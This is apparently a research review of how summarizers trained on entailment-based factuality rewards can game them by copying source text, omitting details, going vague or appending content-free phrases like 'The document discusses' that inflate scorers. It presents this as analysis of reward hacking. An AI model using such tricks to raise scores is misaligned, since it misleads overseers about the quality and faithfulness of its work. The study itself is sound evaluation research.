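The Mill Bridge item contains about six facts: the council closed the bridge, this happened in November, engineers found cracks, the cracks were in two supports, repairs will cost about £400,000, and the bridge should reopen in March. If all six matter, the copied summary, which includes four, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67. "The council closed Mill Bridge" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.17. "There is a problem with a bridge" also has a precision of 1, but its recall is 0 because it includes none of the six facts.

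An entailment reward measures something like precision and doesn't penalize a summary for what it leaves out. It matches precision only loosely when the scorer accepts or rejects a whole text, because one error then lowers the reward as much as many would. Min and colleagues score biographies by the share of facts that are supported, and they state that this score measures precision and not recall, so a model can raise it by giving fewer facts. The score also excludes questions that a model declines to answer, and ChatGPT declined 14% of the questions it was asked.

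Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, note that a response with one correct fact and a response with fifty both have perfect precision, but fifty facts are much harder to get right. Even if each fact independently has a 99% chance of being correct, all fifty are correct only 61% of the time. They add that recall is hard to calculate for open questions because nobody can list every relevant fact. Recall is easier to calculate for summarization because all the relevant facts are in the source, but someone still has to decide which facts matter, and an entailment scorer does not decide that.

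### Perfect and biased scorers

Copying, omission and vagueness can raise the reward even when the scorer is perfect. If the policy makes more mistakes in its own sentences than in copied ones, a perfect scorer will still accept more of the copied ones, and omission and vagueness will still reduce the number of mistakes. With a perfect scorer, these incentives weaken as the policy makes fewer mistakes. A policy that made none would get the full reward for copied, vague and detailed summaries alike, so the reward would neither encourage nor discourage informative summaries.

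A checker that rejects accurate paraphrases more often than accurate copies adds to the incentive to copy. In the earlier example, the checker accepted 80% of self-written sentences and 97% of copied ones. Suppose the source supports 90% of the self-written sentences, but the checker rejects one in nine of these and makes no other mistakes. The policy's errors then account for 0.07 of the 0.17 gap, and the checker's errors account for the other 0.10.

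If every sentence the policy wrote itself were accurate, a perfect scorer would accept them all, and copying would no longer help. The biased scorer would accept only 89%, so copying would still raise the reward by 0.08, and making the policy more accurate can't remove that part of the incentive. Pham and colleagues report that human annotators also found more errors in self-written sentences than in copied ones, so at least part of the gap they measured reflects a real difference in accuracy.

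Scorers can also be biased toward features other than copying. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tests whether scores rise when a summary gains a phrase with no factual content, such as "The summary entails information in the document." If a scorer wrongly rewards such a phrase, a policy could learn to add it to every summary.

### When copying is wanted

Whether copying counts as reward hacking depends on what the summary is for. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer questions by reusing as much of the source's wording as possible. They have in mind uses such as questions about rare diseases, where patients and even doctors may not know enough to notice that a paraphrase has changed the meaning. They argue that copied text is itself evidence of faithfulness. This is convincing if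 the reader has the source at hand, but a reader who sees only the answer can't tell which sentences are copied.

Copying alone was not enough for their purpose either. One of their methods selects and reorders relevant sentences, which tends to make the answer less fluent when connecting phrases are missing. Another allows short transitions between the copied parts. When choosing training examples, they also require the answers to be relevant and readable. An entailment reward encourages copying without requiring relevance or readability, so it can be high for a quotation that doesn't help the reader. Pham and colleagues accept that ordinary faithfulness rewards suit applications where verbatim text is wanted. The objection is therefore sound for quotation tools but much weaker for summarizers meant to condense a text in new words.

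### Whether accurate paraphrase can do as well

A policy could also reach the maximum reward by paraphrasing accurately. Ladhak and colleagues found evidence that faithful paraphrases are often available. They trained four summarizers on references with different amounts of copying and, for each article, used human judgments to pick the most abstractive of the most faithful outputs. On Gigaword headlines, the chosen summaries were more faithful than those of an ordinary summarizer (98% against 83%) and copied less (64% coverage against 76%). But this selection relied on human judgments and favored new wording whenever faithfulness allowed it, while an entailment reward includes no preference for new wording.

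The incentive to copy doesn't guarantee that a policy will copy. R rises by s_c − s_a per unit increase in ρ, the share of sentences that are copied, and by 1 − ρ per unit increase in s_a, the score of the policy's own sentences. With s_a = 0.80 and s_c = 0.97, raising s_a by 0.05 adds 0.04 to the reward if 20% of the sentences are copied, but only 0.01 if 80% are. Whichever the policy learns first, copying or writing better sentences of its own, reduces what it can gain from the other. Whether it ends up copying may depend on how the model wrote before training and on which change it learns faster.

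## Entailment scores and copying in systems not trained on them

A policy can gain from copying only if the scorer gives copied text higher scores than reworded text. Researchers can check this on summarizers that were not trained on the score, using human judgments to help separate real differences in accuracy from scorer bias. These tests measure the incentive to copy, but they don't establish whether a policy trained on the score would learn to do so.

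### Copying, scores and human judgments

Ladhak and colleagues applied three automatic scorers to five Gigaword summarizers. One was an entailment model. Another, FactCC, is a classifier trained on source sentences and versions of them with errors added by rule. The third, dependency arc entailment (DAE), checks whether the source supports each grammatical link between words in the summary. All three gave higher average scores to the summarizers with higher average coverage.

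The five summarizers differed in their training references. Ladhak and colleagues sorted Gigaword's training pairs into four groups by the coverage of the reference and fine-tuned BART, a pretrained language model, on each group. A fifth model learned from all the pairs. For each model, three crowdworkers judged whether each of 200 summaries was faithful, and the faithfulness score is the share of judgments in favor:

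| Training references | Coverage of the output | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the lowest coverage | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Quarter with the highest coverage | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| All | 76.1% | 83.3% |

People also rated the summarizers that copied more as more faithful, so at least part of the link between copying and entailment scores reflects real faithfulness. The gain in faithfulness shrinks as copying increases. From the second quarter to the third, coverage rises by 13 points and faithfulness by 7, but the next 13 points of coverage add only 2.5 points of faithfulness.

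These models differ in more than how much they copy. A reference word that does not occur in the source may belong to a paraphrase or to an unsupported addition, and coverage does not distinguish the two. The low-coverage references probably contain more additions, so a model trained on them may learn to invent details as well as to reword. On Gigaword, neither articles nor references differ much in length across the four groups, so length does not explain the results. On WikiHow, the highest-coverage references average 5.5 words and the lowest-coverage ones 7.6, so the model that copies most may make fewer errors partly because it writes less.

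Dreyer and colleagues avoided the problem of different training data by changing how much a single trained model copies. While the model generates a summary, they multiply the summary's probability by a factor for each fragment f that it copies:

λ(f) = 2^(−|f|²/h²)

Here |f| is the fragment's length in words and h is a constant. With h = 4, a four-word fragment halves the summary's probability. An eight-word fragment divides it by 16, but two separate four-word fragments divide it by only 4. Multiplying by 1/λ(f) instead of λ(f) rewards copying.

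The MINT score measures abstractiveness as 1 minus the harmonic mean of five overlaps with the source. These are the shares of the summary's single words, word pairs, three-word runs and four-word runs that occur in the source, and the common subsequence ratio. A summary that copies source sentences in order scores 0. Replacing two of the fifteen words in the supreme court sentence with synonyms gives overlaps of 0.87, 0.71, 0.54, 0.33 and 0.87. Their harmonic mean is 0.58, so two synonyms are enough for a fairly high MINT score of about 0.42, ignoring a small smoothing correction.

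For each setting, annotators judged one randomly chosen sentence from each of 600 summaries. The results for BART models trained on CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, in percent, were:

| Setting | CNN/DM: MINT | CNN/DM: faithful | XSum: MINT | XSum: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rewarded, h = 1 | not tried | not tried | 55.8 | 53.7 |
| Copying rewarded, h = 2 | 9.7 | 94.8 | 74.5 | 51.7 |
| No constraint | 17.6 | 91.2 | 80.8 | 45.3 |
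| Copying penalized, h = 4 | 43.5 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 43.7 |
| Copying penalized, h = 2 | 70.8 | 76.7 | 88.3 | 40.7 |

Both models were more faithful when they copied more. Each model's parameters stayed the same throughout, so training data can't explain the trend. However, the penalty itself may cause some errors, because it pushes the model toward low-probability wording. A summarizer that had learned to reword well might lose less faithfulness.

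The difference in faithfulness between the two models is larger than the effect of copying. The CNN/Daily Mail model at a MINT score of 70.8 was more faithful than the XSum model at 55.8, although it copied less. Dreyer and colleagues estimate from trend lines that at a MINT score of 50, the CNN/Daily Mail model would be 84.4% faithful and the XSum model 56.7%. The articles differ too, but the XSum model probably learned from its reference summaries to add facts, and making it copy more only partly corrects that habit.

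Pham and colleagues measured the gap for individual sentences in longer answers. Before any training on the reward, four language models wrote eight answers to each question in four datasets. Three checkers then judged every sentence against the retrieved passages. Averaged over the four models, they rejected these percentages of self-written and copied sentences:

| Dataset | Reward's checker: self-written / copied | MiniCheck-Flan-T5: self-written / copied | AlignScore: self-written / copied |
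|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 19 / 6 | 19 / 7 | 16 / 8 |
| RAGTruth | 10 / 4 | 16 / 8 | 8 / 5 |
| ClapNQ | 6 / 2 | 16 / 7 | 5 / 1 |
| ELI5 | 27 / 6 | 31 / 9 | 18 / 9 |

The checker that Pham and colleagues use for the reward rejected self-written sentences 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the dataset. The gap was widest on ELI5, where the models wrote most of their answers themselves. The other two checkers, which are not used in training, rejected more self-written than copied sentences in 31 of 32 combinations of model, dataset and checker.

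Human labels show the same pattern. RAGTruth includes answers in which annotators marked the unsupported parts. Across 131,087 sentences, 12.2% of the self-written ones contained an error, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones. The error rate was 13.7% in the tenth of sentences that copied least and 0.6% in the tenth that copied most. The human ratio of 6.4 to 1 is larger than any of the three checkers' average ratios on RAGTruth, so there is no sign here that the checkers exaggerate the gap. But this is only a loose comparison, because the annotators and the checkers judged different answers.

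Copied sentences might also tend to answer easier questions, so Pham and colleagues compared answers to the same question. Those that copied more still had higher entailment rewards, for every model and dataset. Picking the answer with the highest reward out of eight, without any training, also increased the amount of copied text in every case.

### How much of the gap is scorer bias?

A scorer can exaggerate a real difference. To find out whether it does, one can compare its scores with human judgments for summarizers that copy different amounts. Dreyer and colleagues published the necessary figures for five summarizers on CNN/Daily Mail, here in order of abstractiveness:

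| Summarizer | MINT | Human judgment | DAE | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGConv | 5.5 | 92.5 | 93.3 | 90.7 |
| BertSum | 14.1 | 90.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| BART | 16.8 | 91.2 | 92.6 | 75.9 |
| BottomUp | 17.2 | 67.3 | 73.9 | 72.9 |
| AbsRL | 18.9 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 86.8 |

PGConv copies the most. FactCC scores it 15 points above BART, although annotators found a difference of only 1.3 points. If FactCC were the reward, switching from BART's style to PGConv's would raise the reward a lot with almost no gain in faithfulness. But FactCC also overrates AbsRL, which copies the least. DAE agrees with the annotators about PGConv and BART and underrates BertSum by 10 points. The table covers five summarizers, with human judgments for only 600 summaries of each. It shows large scorer errors that don't consistently favor copying.

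One likely source of such errors is a shortcut that entailment models can learn, which is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested models for this shortcut in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. The assumption is right for "The judge was paid by the actor", which entails "The actor paid the judge." It is wrong for "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but doesn't entail that hypothesis. They also tested two narrower versions. One accepts any unbroken piece of the premise, such as "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced." The other accepts any complete clause, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran."

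Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 examples built from templates, and the shortcuts give the wrong answer on half of the examples. Four models trained on MultiNLI were nearly always correct when the shortcut gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, the strongest of the four, always predicted entailment when the subject and object had changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge." Three linguists averaged 97%, so the examples were not unreasonably hard. Crowdworkers averaged 76% and did about equally well whether or not the shortcut worked, so their mistakes had a different cause.

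The training data encourages the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MultiNLI examples in which word overlap gives the right answer and 261 in which it gives the wrong one. When they added 30,000 examples like those in HANS, about 8% of the original training set, most of the models did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI did not fall. The improvement did not always carry over to new sentence types. When the added examples left out passives whose correct answer was "entailed", BERT got every such passive wrong. It may have learned to reject all passives rather than how they work.

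A scorer with this shortcut would accept the wrong Mill Bridge summary, "The council closed Mill Bridge in March after engineers found cracks", because every word occurs in the source. It would also accept misleading combinations of source fragments. The shortcut usually gives the right answer for complete sentences copied from the source. HANS therefore shows how a scorer can overrate text that recombines source words, but it does not test whether a scorer rejects accurate paraphrases in new words. Rejecting those paraphrases would also increase the incentive to copy.

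The HANS results come from small models from 2019. The shortcut may be weaker in Roit and colleagues' scorer, which is much larger and was trained with deliberately misleading examples, but the BERT results can't confirm this. Word overlap still misleads some newer evaluation methods. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs XSum references with machine-written text that has high word overlap but is not a summary. BERTScore, which compares representations of words in context, failed on 64% of the examples. BARTScore, which uses the probability a language model assigns to a text, failed on 20%. Neither is an entailment scorer, so these rates don't apply directly to an entailment reward.

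Pham and colleagues tested two current checkers on sentences that two models had written themselves. They left out vacuous sentences and sorted the rest into thirds by similarity to the closest source sentence. The reward's checker accepted 74.8% of the least similar third, 86.2% of the middle third and 91.4% of the most similar third. The second checker gave nearly the same pattern. Acceptance therefore rises with similarity to the source even among sentences that don't meet the definition of copying. But closer paraphrases may contain fewer errors, and without human judgments these figures can't show whether the higher acceptance reflects accuracy or bias.

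### Raising scores without correcting anything

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Sanjana Ramprasad and Byron Wallace examined six scorers. QuestEval generates questions and compares answers, and SummaC-Conv uses an entailment model. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained for evaluation. For the sixth scorer, which they call ChatGPT-DA, they prompted GPT-4 to rate the summary.

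Ramprasad and Wallace first trained a small neural network to predict human judgments from simple features such as shared word pairs, shared names, the proportion of new words and the summary's relative length. On datasets it had not seen, the network roughly matched QuestEval, SummaC-Conv and UniEval at judging document summaries and beat them on dialogue summaries. AlignScore, MiniCheck and ChatGPT-DA did better than the network. Simple features are therefore enough to match some of these scorers on these datasets, but, as Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge, a scorer could reach the same answers by other means.

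Editing the summaries gives more direct evidence. They took summaries that contained errors and compared correcting the error with leaving it in and adding an irrelevant sentence from the source. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv rose more for the added sentence than for the correction. AlignScore and UniEval rose about equally for both, while MiniCheck and ChatGPT-DA rose more for the correction. Any score that averages over sentences can be expected to rise somewhat, because the source supports the added sentence. But as a reward, any of the first four scores would value quoting something irrelevant about as much as fixing a mistake, or more.

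Their last test used phrases with no factual content. To find candidates, they looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the fifth of summaries that each scorer rated highest. One phrase was "the document discusses", which is not even a sentence. The other was a claim of consistency, such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses", with slightly different wording for each scorer. They scored each phrase by itself in place of the summary, and then added to the end of it:

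| Scorer | Phrase in place of the summary | Phrase added to the summary | Selected example of an addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | almost no effect | almost no effect | none given |
| SummaC-Conv | rises by over 0.2 | rises by 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.26 to 0.85 |
| UniEval | rises by over 0.2 | rises by 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.48 to 0.74 |
| AlignScore | rises by over 0.2 | rises by 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.33 to 0.76 |
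| MiniCheck | rises by over 0.2 | rises by 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.005 to 0.49 |
| ChatGPT-DA | falls | falls | none given |

The examples are extreme, and the average increases are much smaller. Even so, the phrases alone raised scores three to eight times as much as replacing small summarizers with larger ones such as GPT-4, especially for the entailment scorer and the models trained for evaluation. That comparison used 115 document-summary pairs.

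All six scorers gave lower scores when the added filler was instead "In any case, understanding complex topics requires a multifaceted approach." Adding a remark that interpretations of the summary may differ raised the scores from MiniCheck and UniEval. ChatGPT-DA's scores, which the other phrases had not raised, rose when this remark replaced the whole summary.

In one example, MiniCheck gave "The document discusses" a score of 0.98, so a policy could also add the phrase as a safe extra sentence to raise its share of supported sentences. But Ramprasad and Wallace searched for these phrases by hand. A policy would have to write one by chance before training could make it more common, and their tests do not measure how likely that is.

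### A trade-off curve as a control

Copying reduces errors, so a new method can look more faithful merely because its summaries copy more. Ladhak and colleagues control for this with their four quartile models. They plot each model's faithfulness against its coverage and join the points into a trade-off curve, which shows how faithful a summarizer can become just by learning from references that copy more. They credit a method only with the difference between its faithfulness and the curve's value at the same coverage, which they call effective faithfulness.

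They tested two methods for training more faithful summarizers. Loss truncation drops training examples that the model predicts very badly, since their references often contain unsupported material. The other method uses DAE to find unsupported words in the references and leaves them out of training. They also built a selector, which chooses among the outputs of the four quartile models. With straight lines between the four points on the Gigaword curve, the results in percent are:

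| Summarizer | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve at that coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all references | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |
| Selector set to favor faithfulness | 79.9 | 88.0 | 87.9 | +0.1 |

Loss truncation and DAE training both make the ordinary summarizer more faithful, but only DAE training gets above the curve, and only on WikiHow. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from copying more.

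The Gigaword figures support the narrower conclusion that training BART on suitable references, with no special method, works about as well as loss truncation. Loss truncation raises faithfulness by 3.8 points, while the curve rises by only 0.6 points over the same increase in coverage, so most of the gain comes from bringing a summarizer that was below the curve almost up to it. The differences are also uncertain, because with 200 summaries per system, each faithfulness score has a standard error of roughly 1.4 to 2.4 points, depending on how much the three judgments of a summary agree.

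To estimate how much summarizers could improve, Ladhak and colleagues built oracles that choose between existing outputs using human judgments. One replaces the ordinary summarizer's output with a more abstractive one if annotators found both faithful, and with a more extractive one if the ordinary output was unfaithful. It has 62% coverage and 91% faithfulness. Another oracle, which chooses freely among the quartile models, reaches 98% faithfulness. These numbers are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same judgments to select and grade the summaries.

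The selector replaces the human judgments with a learned scorer. Ladhak and colleagues fine-tuned FactCC on their annotations of the quartile models' summaries, testing it on articles held out from each round of training. For each article, the selector takes the most abstractive of the four summaries that scores above a threshold. The selected summaries were slightly more faithful than the ordinary summarizer's and copied much less, though a threshold that gives more weight to faithfulness leads to more copying. Without the fine-tuning, FactCC did not work well on this data. An imperfect scorer can therefore help reduce copying when the selection rule explicitly prefers new wording, but this one needed human labels for summaries from the same dataset.

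### Combining faithfulness and abstractiveness

Building a trade-off curve takes several trained models and human judgments for each. Dreyer and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative for comparing finished systems, a weighted average of faithfulness F and abstractiveness A:

adjusted score = (2F + A) / 3

A is the MINT score. F can come from annotators or from an automatic scorer. On CNN/Daily Mail, annotators found PGConv more faithful than BART (92.5% against 91.2%), but PGConv copies more, with a MINT score of 5.5 against BART's 16.8. The adjusted scores are

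PGConv: (2 × 92.5 + 5.5) / 3 = 63.5

BART: (2 × 91.2 + 16.8) / 3 = 66.4

so BART comes out ahead. The difference in faithfulness is small enough to be noise. When Dreyer and colleagues had one set of 600 summaries judged twice, the results were 91.2% and 92.0%. BART's lead doesn't depend much on the weights either. Faithfulness would have to count 8.7 times as much as abstractiveness before the two systems tied.

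In other cases the weights matter more. A summarizer can make up for losing one point of faithfulness by gaining two points of abstractiveness. In the decoding experiment, the CNN/Daily Mail model's adjusted score rises from 66.7 with no constraint to 74.7 with the strongest penalty on copying, although the share of faithful sentences falls from 91.2% to 76.7%. Most readers of news summaries would probably not consider that an improvement. Dreyer and colleagues accept that no weighting is correct in advance and follow a convention of giving the more important quantity twice the weight. The trade-off curve doesn't require a choice of weights, since it compares systems at the same coverage.

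Neither method measures informativeness. The vague Mill Bridge summary, "There is a problem with a bridge", has a MINT score above 0.85, so its adjusted score is above 0.95, whereas the copied summary gets 0.67. A summarizer that wrote only vague sentences like this one would also lie far above a trade-off curve.

But less copying doesn't necessarily mean less information. Dreyer and colleagues asked annotators to compare CNN/Daily Mail summaries written with and without the moderate penalty on copying (h = 4). The annotators found the version with the penalty, which was more abstractive, more informative in 46.5% of cases and the version without it more informative in 36.5%. For XSum, where the summaries were already abstractive, they saw no difference in 64.7% of cases and otherwise slightly preferred the version without the penalty.

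### Applying the control to entailment-trained policies

Neither Ladhak and colleagues nor Dreyer and colleagues evaluated a policy trained on an entailment reward. Pham and colleagues made a related comparison for policies trained with a modified reward that gives no credit for copied sentences. They sorted the sentences the models wrote themselves into thirds by similarity to the source, then compared each trained policy with its starting model within each third. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the trained policy had the lower error rate in 58 of 60 comparisons, so staying closer to the source's wording doesn't explain the improvement.

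This is a weaker control than the trade-off curve in one respect, because an automatic judge supplied the error rates. It also doesn't show how a policy trained on an ordinary entailment reward would compare. To place such a policy on a curve like Ladhak and colleagues', researchers would have to train quartile models on the same dataset and collect human judgments for all of them. The result would depend on the dataset. On XSum, the control models would learn from their references to add unsupported facts, so a policy could beat them just by unlearning that, without getting better at paraphrasing.

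## Training experiments on short summaries

On XSum, a policy can raise its reward by dropping invented facts, copying from the article, or leaving out details the article supports. Roit and colleagues measured entailment, copying and length on the same summaries, so their results allow a rough estimate of how much of each happened.

### Entailment feedback on XSum

They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on XSum's references, then continued training it with RLEF in separate runs with a light KL penalty (α = 0.1) and a stronger one (α = 0.2). For comparison, they used the same entailment scorer in two supervised methods. "Filtered" drops every training pair whose reference the scorer rejects. "CTRL" keeps all the pairs but puts a phrase before each article to mark whether the scorer accepted its reference. At test time, every article gets the phrase for accepted references.

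Filtering kept 60% of the training pairs, but human raters accepted less than a quarter of the references they checked, so the scorer is much more lenient than people.

Roit and colleagues also trained a 220-million-parameter T5 model and compared it with two existing methods. CLIFF trains a summarizer to distinguish reference summaries from versions with deliberate errors. FactPegasus combines specially designed pretraining, cleaned training data and training similar to CLIFF's. In the results below, "entailment" is the percentage of summaries that the scorer accepts, and Q² is a separate measure that generates questions from the summary and checks the answers against the source.

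| Summarizer | Entailment | Q² | ROUGE-1 | Coverage (%) | Density | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 11B | 63.9 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 68.9 | 0.79 | 21.7 |
| Filtered, 11B | 74.5 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 69.2 | 0.81 | 20.7 |
| CTRL, 11B | 71.6 | 43.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 0.82 | 20.9 |
| RLEF, stronger penalty, 11B | 83.2 | 48.4 | 44.8 | 72.1 | 0.91 | 20.1 |
| RLEF, light penalty, 11B | 94.7 | 54.8 | 41.8 | 75.0 | 0.98 | 17.7 |
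| Supervised, 220M | 52.4 | 36.2 | 39.8 | 71.8 | 0.87 | 20.5 |
| RLEF, light penalty, 220M | 79.9 | 46.7 | 38.1 | 76.1 | 1.06 | 17.7 |
| CLIFF | 68.2 | 45.7 | 45.2 | 73.4 | 1.21 | 20.9 |
| FactPegasus | 62.0 | 42.7 | 37.2 | 78.3 | 1.42 | 18.5 |

With the light penalty, the large policy's entailment rate rose from 63.9% to 94.7%. The same scorer supplied the training reward, so this rise mostly confirms that the training algorithm worked. Q² is better evidence because it was not used in training, and it rose from 41.1 to 54.8. Human raters also found the summaries more faithful.

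Filtered and CTRL hardly changed length or copying, but they gained only 8 to 11 points of entailment from the same scorer. CLIFF and FactPegasus both copy more than the small RLEF policy, as measured by density, yet have lower entailment scores. These systems don't all start from the same model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

ROUGE-1 fell by 3.5 points under the light penalty. This drop is weak evidence of lower quality because XSum's reference summaries are flawed and a shorter summary has fewer words that could match them.

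### Coverage rises when invented words disappear

The increase in coverage from 68.9% to 75.0% could come from more copying or from the removal of words that the source doesn't contain, because coverage is the share of a summary's words that appear in the source. Suppose a supervised model summarizes the Mill Bridge item as "Victorian Mill Bridge near Derby has closed because of cracks." The item doesn't mention the bridge's age or location. Training removes both additions and leaves "Mill Bridge has closed because of cracks."

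| Summary | Words | Shared words | Coverage | Density | Density ÷ coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the additions | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Without them | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.4 |

Coverage and density both rise by 43%, although the summary has gained no words from the source. The last column, density divided by coverage, is more informative here because deleting isolated new words leaves it unchanged. It gives the average length of the fragment that a *shared* word belongs to.

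The same arithmetic works roughly for Roit and colleagues' averages. The supervised model's summaries average 21.7 words, of which about 15.0 are shared with the article and 6.7 are new. The lightly regularized policy's summaries average about 13.3 shared words and 4.4 new ones. Coverage rises even though the average summary shares fewer words with the article, because new words fell by about a third and shared words by only about a ninth.

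Density divided by coverage rises from 1.15 to 1.31, a small shift toward longer fragments. Deleting new words does not easily explain this shift by itself, although it can join two fragments when the deleted word stood between words that are neighbors in the article. The average fragment is still closer to one word than to two.

The average density could hide a few summaries copied whole from the source. A 17.7-word summary copied this way has a density of 17.7. If the other summaries still averaged 0.79, about one whole copy in every 90 summaries would account for the rise to 0.98. Whole copies can't be much more common than that unless the other summaries came to copy less.

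Roit and colleagues also interpret the density figures as a sign that the policy does not resort to copying, and the higher coverage as a sign of fewer hallucinations. The second interpretation is plausible but not certain, because some of the words absent from the source that the policy no longer produces may have belonged to accurate paraphrases.

### Sixty summaries that changed verdict

To see what the policy was changing, Roit and colleagues took 200 articles and collected the summaries that the policy wrote for them at intervals of 4,000 training steps. They then picked 60 cases in which the scorer's verdict changed between one checkpoint and the next. Most summaries changed verdict only once, from not entailed to entailed. Some of the 60 changed in more than one way:

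| Change | Cases out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Left out a detail, such as a place, time or cause | 27 |
| Changed what the summary claims happened | 16 |
| Replaced a detail with a broader description | 13 |
| Replaced a person or other participant | 8 |

A few other changes fit none of these groups. In most of the 60 cases, the main event and main participants stayed the same throughout training.

One summary reported that two astronauts had landed in Florida after a year on the International Space Station. The later version said they had "returned to Earth". Another summary reported that Afghan forces had repelled a Taliban advance on Kunduz, but its later version said only that they had been battling the Taliban there.

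One example of omission involves a boy's death at a water park. The earlier summary reports that two people were arrested on suspicion of manslaughter, but the later one omits the reason for the arrests. The boy's age also changed, from three to four. If the article gives his age as four, that correction alone may have changed the verdict, and the policy may not have needed to drop the reason for the arrests.

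Up to 40 of the 60 cases involve omissions or broader descriptions, depending on how many summaries fall into both categories. This is good evidence that the policy often improves entailment by claiming less. It is weaker evidence about copying, because the categories describe changes in meaning, and a broader description could still use the article's own words.

The choice of sample probably affects the proportions. Roit and colleagues looked only at changes that altered the scorer's verdict, so the sample excludes omissions from summaries the scorer already accepted. They also inspected the policy with the stronger KL penalty, whose summaries are only 1.6 words shorter than the supervised model's. The policy with the weaker penalty writes summaries 4 words shorter than the supervised model's, so it may omit details more often.

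### Reddit posts and news articles

On TL;DR, the supervised model's summaries already passed the entailment test 94.1% of the time. Roit and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter policy on these Reddit posts with the light penalty and then also tested it on CNN/Daily Mail, without any training on news. They compared it with the policy that Stiennon and colleagues had trained on human preferences:

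| Test data | Summarizer | Entailment | Coverage (%) | Density | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Supervised | 94.1 | 91.4 | 3.86 | 27.7 |
| TL;DR | RLEF | 99.4 | 92.9 | 4.14 | 26.6 |
| TL;DR | Human preferences | 94.6 | 89.2 | 3.56 | 37.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Supervised | 92.5 | 94.7 | 5.50 | 30.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | RLEF | 95.0 | 95.2 | 5.32 | 28.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Human preferences | 91.5 | 93.1 | 4.85 | 32.7 |

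The RLEF policy's density rises a little on TL;DR and falls a little on CNN/Daily Mail. If entailment feedback had taught the policy to copy in general, density should have risen on CNN/Daily Mail too, since its news articles contain many sentences that would work as summaries. The policy's summaries are 4% shorter on TL;DR and 7% shorter on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 18% on XSum.

These small changes are expected when nearly every summary passes from the start, because the policy can then gain little from the logarithmic reward. TL;DR is therefore a weak test of what happens under strong pressure, even though its summaries contain enough copied text to make copying easy to reinforce.

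### An ensemble that agrees

Part of the problem could be that a policy exploits the mistakes of one scorer. A possible remedy is to use several scorers and give a high reward only when they agree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* on three tasks, including XSum with an entailment reward.

They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes. The five differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the sample of text the model sees. They then fine-tuned each model five times on ANLI, again with different seeds, which gave 25 entailment scorers per size. Average accuracy on held-out ANLI examples was 87% for the smallest size and 91% for the largest, with little variation among scorers of the same size.

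An ensemble consists of five scorers. In a "pretrain ensemble" each has a different pretraining seed, and in a "finetune ensemble" all five share one pretrained model. The reward is the mean of the five scores, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. With made-up scores for two Mill Bridge summaries, these work as follows:

| Summary | Five scores | Mean | Median | Mean − s.d. | Minimum |
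|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The council closed Mill Bridge in March" | 0.90, 0.20, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| "There is a problem with a bridge" | 0.97, 0.98, 0.96, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

A policy trained on the scorer that gives 0.90 could learn to write the wrong month. Every version of the ensemble prevents this because the other four scorers reject the summary. But all five scorers accept the vague summary, so no version of the ensemble prevents it.

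Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on XSum's reference summaries, then trained it on the entailment reward using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. During reinforcement learning, the summaries quickly became shorter and the share of numbers in them fell, both with each of the five scorers alone and with the ensemble. When measured with a larger scorer reserved for evaluation, ensembles were only slightly better than single scorers on this task, and pretrain ensembles had almost no advantage over finetune ensembles.

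Ensembles did help when the reward came from human preferences. On TL;DR, two preference scorers with different pretraining seeds chose the same best summary out of 16 less than half the time, which left room for an ensemble to help. With the largest scorers, the best of 64 summaries beat the supervised model's output 85% of the time when a single scorer chose it and 90% of the time when a pretrain ensemble did.

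Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the entailment scorers reward the same simple strategy of writing little. More generally, they attribute the failure of ensembles to outputs that are so far from the scorers' training data that all the scorers extrapolate wrongly in the same direction. With entailment, though, an ensemble can fail even if every scorer is right. Five perfect scorers would also accept a vague summary, because the reward leaves out informativeness and an ensemble can only correct errors in measuring entailment.

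The loss of numbers is slightly ambiguous evidence. A supervised XSum model invents some of its numbers, and dropping those improves a summary. Eisenstein and colleagues counted numbers without checking them against the article, so part of the decline may be an improvement. They also tracked only length and numbers on XSum, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the policy copied more.

### Recent work with preference pairs

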